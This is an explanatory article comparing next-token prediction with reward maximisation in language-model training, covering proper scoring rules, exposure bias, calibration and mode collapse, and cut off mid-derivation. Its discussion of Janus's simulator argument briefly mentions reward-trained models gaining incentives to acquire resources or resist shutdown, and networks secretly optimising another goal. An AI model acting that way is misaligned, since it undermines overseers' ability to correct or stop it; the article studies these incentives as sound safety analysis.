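# The simulation objective in self-supervised learning: how predictive accuracy differs from reward maximisation

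## What a predictor and a reward maximiser are each trained to do

The simulation objective is a training target for machine-learning models, which learn to match the patterns in existing data one step at a time. Its best-known use is in the first stage of training large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In that stage, a model receives text that people wrote and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its score depends on how much probability it assigned to the piece that came next. Many writers call this same objective the prediction objective.

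Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise reward. The model produces an output, such as an answer or a computer program, a separate procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In 2022 a writer who uses the name Janus argued that the difference between this and training on prediction matters for AI safety, because a model scored only on its predictions of other people's text gains nothing in training by influencing the world.

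### Predicting text that already exists

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, usually a short word or a part of a longer one. The text that the model has in front of it at any moment is the context. Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." and suppose that each word, and the full stop, makes one token. Cut at every point, the sentence yields five exercises:

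| Context | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| The | ferry |
| The ferry | leaves |
| The ferry leaves | at |
| The ferry leaves at | noon |
| The ferry leaves at noon | . |

This is called self-supervised learning because the text supplies both the input and the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. *RLP*, a 2025 paper on training methods, traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1951 and describes next-token prediction as still the standard objective for pretraining, the first stage of training.

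Suppose that in the fourth row the network gives "noon" a probability of 0.25 and spreads the rest over "ten", "six", "the" and thousands of less likely tokens. Its loss on that row is the negative logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would have been 0.69. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the objective for a whole dataset, which in slightly tidied notation is to minimise

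$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right].$$

Here $x$ is a text from the dataset $D$, $|x|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the network assigns to the $i$-th token given the tokens before it. The sum includes the first token, which the network predicts from an empty context. This measure, log loss, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting true probabilities.

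The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output probabilities for a given context. Gradient descent adjusts them. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After one step, the probability of "noon" following "The ferry leaves at" might be 0.26. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

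Pretraining changes only the model's parameters, not the text. If the model gives "ten" a higher probability than "noon" in the fourth row, the fifth row still contains "noon", because the author wrote it. Pretraining doesn't sample the model's outputs and feed them back to it. Engineers call this teacher forcing, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes the corpus text as off-policy data, meaning that it comes from somewhere other than the model being trained.

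A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. To generate text with it, someone draws a token from its probabilities, adds that token to the context, and runs the network again on the longer context. Text made this way is called a rollout. For example, someone might draw "ten" after "The ferry leaves at" and continue from there, and the model would then give probabilities for a text that may not appear in its training data. People generate rollouts after pretraining is finished, so rollouts play no part in how the model got its parameters.

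### Maximising a score on one's own output

In the standard reinforcement learning loop, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, an agent observes the current state of its environment, chooses an action according to its policy, and receives a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model already has a policy in this sense. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network's output probabilities. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably.

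In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a language model has to find a path through a graph and write it inside a marked box. The reward function compares the contents of the box with the true path. A small version of this task has four stations, where A connects to B and C, B connects to D, and C is a dead end. The prompt asks for a route from A to D, so the right answer is A, B, D.

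Suppose the model always writes A first, then B with probability 0.2 or C with probability 0.8, and after "A, B" it writes D half the time. The sequence "A, B, D" gets a reward of 1, and any other sequence gets 0. The model writes "A, B, D" with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.1. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the full sequence of states and actions in it is called a trajectory.

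The reward here arrives only at the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 paper that matches the parts of the standard reinforcement learning loop to the parts of text generation, treats this as the typical case and sets the reward at zero for every intermediate token. It also notes that the environment only adds the chosen token to the existing text, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. Token B therefore receives no reward of its own, but it earns credit because a path through it can reach D. Token C earns no credit because no path through it can reach D.

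Training looks for parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;R(x,y),$$

where $x$ is now a prompt, $y$ is a response sampled from the model, and $R$ is the reward. The important symbol is the $\theta$ under the second expectation. In the formula for log loss the parameters affect only the probabilities assigned to a text that is already there. In this one they also determine which texts turn up to be scored. A policy that has learned to write B after A will meet the context "A, B" more often, and a predictor's parameters have no such effect on the contexts in its training data.

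REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for this purpose, samples responses and then adjusts the parameters to raise the log probability of each response in proportion to its reward. In the station task, a successful rollout would raise the probability of B after "A" and of D after "A, B". *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares this with a simpler method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which samples responses, discards those with zero reward, trains the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token objective, and repeats the process with the updated model. This loop uses the same log loss as pretraining, so one can't tell a predictor from a reward maximiser by the loss alone. One also needs to know who wrote the text and whether a reward affected which texts the model learned from.

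According to *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning on language models typically samples from one policy while updating another, and engineers have to correct for the mismatch. "On-policy" training, which means training on outputs the model itself produced, is therefore often an approximation. The sampled text still comes from a model, and the reward for that text still drives the update.

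### Janus's claim

Janus published the argument in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, after working on it at the AI-safety company Conjecture. Much AI safety theory at that time concerned powerful systems with goals. But the most striking systems available, above all OpenAI's GPT-3, were trained to predict the next token, and Janus thought the existing categories described them badly.

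Several of those categories appear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent acts to bring about some objective, an oracle gives true answers to questions, and a tool does one specific job. A base model can imitate any of these for a while if the context calls for it, but its training doesn't single any of them out. Given a bare question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. If most people get an answer wrong, a model that predicts their text well will give the wrong answer a high probability, so training it to predict text doesn't make it an oracle.

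Janus proposed the term "simulator" for the missing category. Repeatedly sampling from a good predictor produces text that unfolds much as human text does, just as a physics program produces motion that follows physical law. The characters in this text, which Janus called simulacra, may have goals that the predictor does not have.

The argument about incentives rests on a narrower definition, which Janus called the strict version of the simulation objective. It covers only models whose output probabilities are scored by a proper scoring rule that measures the error of a single prediction step. Under such a rule, a probability of 0.25 for "noon" is scored only against what the text contains at that point, regardless of what the prediction might cause. Janus described this pressure as "deontological", after the kind of ethics that judges acts in themselves. A reward on whole trajectories, by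 contrast, depends on what an output leads to. Janus concluded that prediction does not encourage behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, in the way that such a reward does.

The strict version excludes some similar methods, such as generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to distinguish them from real data. The first network may match the real distribution very closely, which makes it a simulator in a loose sense. But it learns from feedback on samples it produced itself, so Janus excluded it.

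"Single step" also needs a qualification, which Janus supplied in a note. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation at one token feeds into the computation at later ones. Gradient descent therefore shapes the computation at "ferry" partly to help predict "noon" three tokens later. This is a kind of looking ahead, but the model's prediction at "ferry" cannot change the later tokens, which are as fixed as the earlier ones.

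This argument concerns the outer objective, the quantity that the training program scores. Janus assumed inner alignment, meaning that the network has learned that objective and no other. The argument would not describe a network that did well on the training data while internally optimising for something else. Janus did not present it as a finding about GPT-3's internals.

One critical reviewer of the essay objected to the word "simulation", pointing to texts in which a cryptographic hash comes before the input that produced it. A hash is a string that anyone can compute from the input, but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The person who wrote such a text had the input first and pasted the two in reverse order. A network that tried to predict the text by replaying the author's steps would have to start with the input, which it has yet to predict. Prediction can thus require quite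 different work from what the author did. Defenders replied that "simulation" describes what happens when one samples from the model repeatedly, not how the network arrives at each probability. That reply seems right as a reading of the essay, and the objection doesn't affect the strict version, since neither of its conditions concerns the network's method. But the word makes it easy to think that the network replays the author's steps, and "prediction objective" avoids that problem.

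### Two stages of one system

In 2020, a leading system could realistically be described as a pure predictor. The frontier systems of 2026 are trained both to predict and to maximise reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by post-training, which covers all later training and here aims to produce an assistant with particular values. It also reviews the model's behaviour in reinforcement-learning environments. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and the commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the summary of its training.

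OpenAI describes its own models similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the system card for GPT-5.5 attributes the habit of OpenAI's reasoning models of thinking at length before answering to reinforcement learning. Comparing a predictor with a reward maximiser therefore largely means comparing two training stages of one network. As *Diversity or Precision?* observes, next-token prediction sets the policy from which reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning modifies a network that is already a predictor.

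Some recent methods mix the stages. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) recasts next-token prediction as a reasoning task, in which the model reasons before it predicts a token and receives a reward when the token matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* does something comparable with longer segments, and *RLP* adds a reward for reasoning that helps with the prediction. All three fall outside Janus's strict version of prediction, even though the final answer comes from ordinary human text, because the model writes its own reasoning into the context and receives a reward for the prediction it leads to.

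Three questions remain. What would a perfect predictor and a perfect reward maximiser each output from the same starting point? If only one of them has a reason to steer events, where does that reason come from? And does a real network trained on one of these scores, or on both in turn, take on the incentives that the score implies?

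## How a proper scoring rule rewards matching the data

A model that minimises log loss perfectly gives every token its probability in the data, given the context. If a token follows a context 70% of the time, the best forecast for that token is 0.70, and a more confident forecast increases the average loss. Statisticians worked out why for human forecasters, such as meteorologists, long before large language models existed.

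### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the event that then occurred, and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write $S(P,x)$ for the reward to a forecaster who quotes the distribution $P$ when event $x$ occurs, and $S(P,Q)$ for the average reward when events follow the distribution $Q$. The rule is proper if

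$$S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

which means that no forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P=Q$. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, some other forecast can tie with the true one.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of $\log p_i$ when event $i$ occurs, and log loss is the negative of this score. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, gives $2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2-1$. Both rules are strictly proper.

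Suppose token A follows a certain context 70% of the time and token B follows it 30% of the time. The table shows the expected loss of three forecasts under these two rules and two others. Zero-one loss counts how often the event the forecaster rated most probable fails to occur. Linear loss is one minus the probability the forecaster gave to the event that occurred. Log loss uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. Lower is better in every column.

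| Forecast for A | Log loss | Quadratic loss | Zero-one loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.420 | 0.30 | 0.420 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.588 | 0.30 | 0.304 |

With a forecast of 0.99 for A, the log loss is 0.01 when A appears but 4.61 when B appears, which happens three times in ten. The model therefore has a lower expected loss if it forecasts 0.70. Zero-one loss is the same at 0.70 and 0.99, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Linear loss is improper because its expected value keeps falling until the forecast for A reaches 1, even though theloss improves whenever the right event gets more probability. It also equals the expected loss of a model that samples one token and incurs a loss of 1 if the token doesn't match the text, so a small change in the scoring rule can change which prediction is best.

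Gneiting and Raftery's main theorem describes every proper rule at once. Leaving aside some technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule for a finite set of events is proper exactly when it has the form

$$S(p,i)=G(p)-\langle G'(p),p\rangle+G'_i(p),$$

where $G$ is a convex function of the forecast, $G'(p)$ is its gradient at $p$, and the angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The rule is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex.

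With two events, $G$ can be drawn as a bowl-shaped curve over the probability of A. If the true probabilities are $q$, the expected score of the forecast $p$ is $G(p)+\langle G'(p),q-p\rangle$, which is the height at $q$ of the tangent that touches the curve at $p$. A tangent to a bowl never rises above the bowl, so forecasting $q$ gives the highest expected score. If the bowl is strictly convex, every other forecast scores lower. For the logarithmic rule, $G(p)=\sum_j p_j\log p_j$. At 0.70 the curve has a height of −0.611, and the tangent that touches at 0.99 passes 0.778 below it, so forecasting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.70 lowers the expected score by 0.778.

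According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general characterisation of proper scoring rules for finite sets of events in 1956. Any strictly convex function yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many. As Gneiting and Raftery recount, Bernardo showed in 1979 that for forecasts of continuous quantities, and under regularity conditions, the logarithmic rule is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability density given to what occurred. Log loss therefore gives no credit for near misses. If the text has "noon", probability that the model gave to "midday" counts for no more than probability that it gave to "giraffe".

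### Log loss as entropy plus divergence

Let $P$ now be the distribution of the data and $Q$ the model's distribution. Adding and subtracting $\log P(x)$ splits the expected log loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)]=\underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}_{H(P)}+\underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are. It doesn't contain $Q$, so training can't reduce it. The other term is the KL divergence from the data to the model, the extra loss from forecasting with $Q$ when the data come from $P$. It equals minus the average of $\log(Q/P)$ under $P$. Because the logarithm is concave, that average is at most the logarithm of the average of $Q/P$, which is at most $\log 1=0$, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when $Q=P$, so the unique optimum is the data's own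 distribution.

In the example, the entropy is 0.611 nats. The forecast of 0.50 adds a divergence of 0.082 and the forecast of 0.99 adds 0.778, which gives the totals in the table. Even a perfect model of these data has a loss of 0.611, so a loss above zero doesn't by itself mean the model can be improved.

Minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the length of a lossless encoding of the text, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) puts it. A good code gives shorter descriptions to more probable tokens. In the example, 0.611 nats is 0.88 bits, so a thousand such choices between A and B take about 880 bits with the right forecast. With the forecast of 0.99, they take about 2,000 bits, twice as many as writing a 0 or a 1 for each token.

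The order of the two distributions matters when the model can't match the data exactly. Minimising log loss minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which averages over the data. The loss is therefore large when a model gives almost no probability to something people do write. Giving some probability to nonsense raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less probability for what people do write. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, concludes that a model with too little capacity will cover everything in the data but sometimes produce things that never occur there. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, averages over the model's own outputs, and minimising it tends to concentrate a limited model on the largest cluster in the data and drop the smaller ones. Huszár thought this direction a better ideal for anyone who only wants natural-looking samples.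 Both directions have the same optimum, $Q=P$, when the model is flexible enough.

Most long contexts occur once in a corpus or not at all, so the network can't look up the 70% in a table and has to infer it from similar contexts. Gneiting and Raftery note that fitting a model by its average score under a strictly proper rule recovers the true parameters as the sample grows without limit, but a real model has finite data and only approaches that limit.

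### Why the target must belong to the context

In a rollout the context contains the model's own tokens, which never happens in pretraining. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, is meant to correct this mismatch by putting some of the model's own tokens into the context during training too. It contributed to the winning entry in that year's MSCOCO image-captioning contest, but Huszár showed that it makes the objective improper.

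At each position, scheduled sampling randomly either keeps the original token in the context or replaces it with one sampled from the model. In both cases, it scores the model's next prediction against the original text. The probability of replacement increases during training.

In a corpus where half the texts read "New York" and half read "Los Angeles", the right forecast after "Los" is 100% "Angeles". The procedure might take a text that reads "New York", replace "New" with a sampled "Los", and keep "York" as the target. If it always replaces the first word, that word is unrelated to the target, and the best forecast after "Los" is 50% "York" and 50% "Angeles". If it replaces the first word half the time, the best forecast is 25% "York" and 75% "Angeles". In both cases, a model that fits this objective perfectly will sometimes write "Los York".

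Huszár showed that, for two-symbol sequences in general, the optimum moves away from the true joint distribution as replacements become more common, until it treats the two symbols as independent. The model then learns which symbols are common at each position and ignores what came before. Huszár speculated that the method had done well in the contest because training stopped before reaching this optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a different remedy, also stated that scheduled sampling is not a consistent estimation strategy.

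The score used the same logarithm as before, but it was no longer proper because the target no longer came from the distribution conditional on the context. Teacher forcing avoids this by leaving the author's text unchanged, so each target still comes from the distribution conditional on its context.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Janus's strict version of the objective scores one prediction step at a time, which might suggest that it neglects anything longer than a step. The chain rule of probability shows otherwise. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe this factorisation as the core method of most deployed language models. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

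$$-\log Q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log Q(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The per-token losses therefore add up to the log loss on the text as a whole. The divergences add up in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) states that every next-token model defines a distribution over whole sequences, and that every such distribution corresponds to some next-token model. Matching the distribution of each token given the tokens before it is therefore the same task as matching the distribution of entire texts.

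Small errors also add up. In the 70/30 example, a forecast of 0.63 instead of 0.70 raises the expected loss by about 0.01 nats. An average excess of that size per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The model then gives a typical text of that length a probability about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times lower than the true distribution does.

Long-range structure affects the total log loss wherever it helps to predict a token. Suppose a story names a ferry, the *Marigold*, in its first line and mentions the name again 900 tokens later. A model that has kept track of the name gives it a probability of 0.5 there, and one that has lost track gives it 0.001. The second model's loss at that point is 6.2 nats higher. Over a text of 1,000 tokens this adds only about 0.006 nats per token, so a model can have a good average loss and still be poor at long-range consistency. A network that can only use a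 limited window of recent tokens may be unable to avoid the extra loss, but that limit comes from the network's design, not from log loss.

None of this conflicts with Janus's argument about incentives, since every forecast in the sum still has a context that the author wrote.

### When a model continues its own text

The formula for the divergence takes expectations over contexts from the data. In a rollout the contexts come from the model, so a low training loss isn't a direct measure of how the model will behave on them.

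This problem arose in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, before it arose in language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that a learned policy influences the situations it will later face, so its errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, stated that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert meets can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps on its own. Roughly, this is because the policy has $T$ chances to err, and one error can cause mistakes in all the remaining steps.

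A simple copying task reproduces the arithmetic of an example by Kääriäinen. Each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s should repeat the one before, and the model miscopies the previous symbol 1% of the time. If it always sees the correct previous symbol, it makes one mistake on average over 100 steps. If it has to copy its own output, it keeps repeating a wrong symbol until another slip happens to correct it, and the expected number of mistakes rises to about 29.

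Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and trains on the answers. Like scheduled sampling, it puts the learner's own outputs into the context, but the expert also supplies a new target that fits that context, which keeps the objective sound. A corpus provides no such expert. If the text is "The ferry leaves at noon." and the model samples "ten" instead of "noon", nobody can ask the writer how the sentence would have continued after "ten".

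The quadratic growth is a worst case, which Ross and colleagues derived from counts of right and wrong actions. Next-token training with log loss can avoid the amplification entirely if the network can represent the true distribution, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The distribution of generated texts then approaches the true one as the number of training texts grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. If the network can't represent the true distribution, log loss can select a model whose squared distance from that distribution grows in proportion to length, even though a better model was available. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums per-token losses faces a penalty that grows with length in this way. A different estimator avoids the penalty in principle, but it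 takes too much computation to be practical.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measured the effect directly. A pretrained model generated sequences of 500 trading messages, and its divergence from real data was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. Further pretraining did not slow this increase, but training against a critic that judged whole sequences reduced the accumulated excess by 26%. The numbers are for trading messages and don't carry over to language models, but the pattern is what one would expect from a model that can't represent its data exactly.

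A different error would affect even a perfect predictor. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. The records don't include the prize's location until the expert opens a box. The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 0.5, and that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

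When the model makes the choice itself, it samples "box 1", adds that to the context, and predicts a prize with certainty, because in all its data a choice of box 1 meant that the prize was there. The real chance is 0.5. The model has treated its own output as evidence of where the prize is, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action imposed from outside, and leaves the probabilities for the prize's location unchanged. The error occurs only when a hidden factor influenced the expert's action and is missing from the model's context. If the context included the prize's location, the model could copy the expert.

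In a rollout that is all text, the model also writes what is in the box. The data contain stories in which someone confidently opens box 1 and finds a prize, so such a story is a valid sample from the data's distribution. The delusion becomes an error when someone treats the output as information about a real box, or when a real box supplies the next part of the context.

### Honesty towards the data

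Writers on scoring rules often say that proper rules encourage honesty. Gneiting and Raftery call a forecaster honest if she reports what she believes instead of another number that would score better, even if her belief is wrong.

A language model in pretraining gets the lowest expected loss by matching the distribution of the text. If 70% of the passages that begin in a certain way go on to repeat a popular myth, the best forecast gives the myth a probability of 0.70. A forecast that moved probability to the truth would have a higher expected loss. A myth may be common on a message board and rare in an encyclopaedia, so a good predictor will give it different probabilities in those contexts. A network may need to represent which claims are true to predict careful writers, but log loss rewards it equally for predicting careless ones.

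The same holds for expressions of confidence. After "I am absolutely", the best forecast for "certain" depends on how often people write that word next, whether or not they have good grounds. A model's numerical probabilities can therefore match the data even when the sentences it generates are overconfident.

### Calibration at the level of meaning

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that claims made at 70% turn out right 70% of the time. Calibration is a weaker condition than matching the data. Suppose that A always follows half of the contexts and follows the other half 40% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% for every context is calibrated, since A appears 70% of the time overall, and has an average log loss of 0.611 nats. A forecaster who says 100% for the first half and 40% for the second is also calibrated, but has an average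 log loss of 0.337 nats. Log loss therefore rewards both calibration and forecasts that are as specific as the evidence allows.

A well-trained predictor should therefore be calibrated on single tokens, but it is less obvious whether it should be calibrated on whole answers. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token probability measures its confidence in the answer they share. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define that confidence by sampling many responses, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share in the largest group. They then ask why next-token training, which makes no use of these groups, should make such shares agree with accuracy.

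Their argument starts from a miscalibrated model. On questions where its largest group of responses has a share of 70%, that group's answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule could improve the model by reducing the group's total probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and scaling up the rest. This would lower the expected log loss on those questions by about 0.023 nats per answer. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss with a simple change, which training on log loss should already have made.

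Nakkiran and colleagues prove the core of this. For any way of grouping responses, a model is perfectly calibrated on the groups exactly when rescaling the largest group according to its share cannot reduce the loss. The proof uses the loss on whole responses, which the chain rule connects to the per-token loss used in training.

The remaining steps are less secure. One assumes that base models have already made any improvement that is easy for them to learn. This assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor, but earlier theory only partly supports it. Another step concerns how a network could make the adjustment token by token. The first token of a response may commit the model to an answer, as "Paris" does, or leave several open, as "The" does. To shift the right amount of probability, the network therefore needs some estimate of which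 answer it will give before it has written any of it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network would suffice if it had such estimates throughout the response, but they don't prove that training would find that addition.

This argument also implies that calibration should fail in some cases. A model can often estimate in advance how likely it is to answer "Paris", but on a mathematics problem that takes many steps, it may be unable to estimate how likely a given answer is until it has worked through them. The argument then gives no reason to expect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this prediction on several families of models, and their results appear later with the other measurements.

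Accuracy here means matching the distribution of answers in the data, even where those answers are false. If the data repeat a myth 70% of the time, a model that gives the myth a probability of 70% is calibrated to the data but badly overconfident that the myth is true. The theorem also depends on the loss being proper. It does not apply to a model trained to maximise a reward, where moving probability away from the data's frequencies may raise the score.

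## How maximising reward changes the best distribution

Take the context that A follows 70% of the time and B follows 30% of the time, and change how the model earns its score. The model now samples one token and receives a reward of 1 if the sample agrees with the data, and 0 otherwise. If it samples A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p.$$

A model that matches the data gets an average reward of 0.58, and a model that always answers A gets 0.70. Expected reward increases linearly with $p$, so it is highest at $p = 1$. Always answering A would still be best if A followed only 51% of the time. This reward is one minus the improper linear loss from the previous section.

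Under log loss, adding probability to A helps less the more A already has, and the best value of $p$ is 0.7. Under the reward, each unit of probability moved from B to A adds 0.7 and subtracts 0.3 whatever the value of $p$, so moving more always increases the expected reward.

### The best policy without a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same point about whole texts. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a model generates the text $x$, and $r(x)$ is the reward for it, the objective is

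$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x).$$

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the highest one. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. If several texts share the highest reward, it can divide the probability among them in any way. In the earlier station task, the best policy writes "A, B, D" every time.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and many later writers call it mode collapse, a mode being a peak of a distribution. Poor exploration can make it worse but isn't the cause. Even if training sampled uniformly from all possible texts, the sum above would have the same maximum. Even if a reward function ranked every possible poem correctly, the best policy would answer every request for a poem with the same one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that people may want only the best output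 for translation or summarisation, but they point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

### The two gradients

Gradient ascent on expected reward requires the gradient of $\sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,r(x)$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$, where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, the gradient of $\pi_\theta(x)$ is $\pi_\theta(x)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)$. The gradient of the sum is therefore the average of $r(x)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)$ over the model's own samples. REINFORCE estimates this average, called the policy gradient.

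In the 70/30 example, suppose one parameter $z$ sets the probability of A through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Increasing $z$ raises $\log p$ at the rate $1-p$ and lowers $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $p$. The two methods compare as follows.

| | Prediction | Reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | The dataset $D$ | The model $\pi_\theta$ |
| Weight on each text | 1 | $R(x)$ |
| Direction of the update | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)]$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)]$ |
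| 70/30 example | $0.7-p$ | $0.4\,p(1-p)$ |
| Value at $p=0.7$ | 0 | 0.084 |

Both methods raise the log probabilities of the texts they train on. Predictive training stops changing $p$ at 0.7, but the policy gradient is positive at every $p$ between 0 and 1, so it keeps pushing the model towards A. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as its average, so that texts with below-average reward lose probability. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes estimates from small samples less noisy.

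Sampling from the model doesn't by itself cause collapse, because weighting the samples differently can cancel its effect. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, describe a family of methods called distributional policy gradients, which sample from the model but weight each text by $P(x)/\pi_\theta(x)$, where $P$ is proportional to a target distribution chosen in advance. A text that the model produces too often gets a small weight. In the example, the weights are $0.7/p$ for A and $0.3/(1-p)$ for B, and the update becomes $0.7-p$ again.

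The ratio $P(x)/\pi_\theta(x)$ takes the place of the reward in this formula, but the method doesn't maximise its average. In the example, that average is $p\times 0.7/p+(1-p)\times 0.3/(1-p)=1$, whatever the value of $p$.

### Imitating one's own successes

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example texts, as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every text and a fixed source of texts. The Self-Taught Reasoner instead trains on the model's own successful responses. If the reward is 0 or 1 and a fraction $\rho$ of samples succeed, the average gradient over the successes is

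$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\mid R(x)=1\big]=\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The gradient for imitating successful samples drawn from the current model is the policy gradient divided by the success rate, so one step of this imitation is a step of reward maximisation. That step changes the model, so the equality no longer holds for the old samples.

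Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses a model that learns to imitate its successes perfectly. Bayes' rule gives the new policy. If the model in the 70/30 example starts by choosing A with probability 0.7, successes with A make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of all samples, and successes with B 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A's share of the successes is therefore 0.49/0.58, or 0.845. A second round with fresh samples raises it to 0.927, and further rounds approach 1. Within each round the model minimises log loss, a proper objective, on fixed texts. The collapse onto A comes from selecting successes, which favours A again in every round.

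Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. To first order, it also gives the largest improvement for a limited change in the policy, where success rates in the existing samples determine the limit. But when two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the model starts by choosing them equally, one round of imitation raises its success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain available from always choosing the better option.

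### A penalty for leaving the base model

The standard protection against collapse is a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the model from which training started:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

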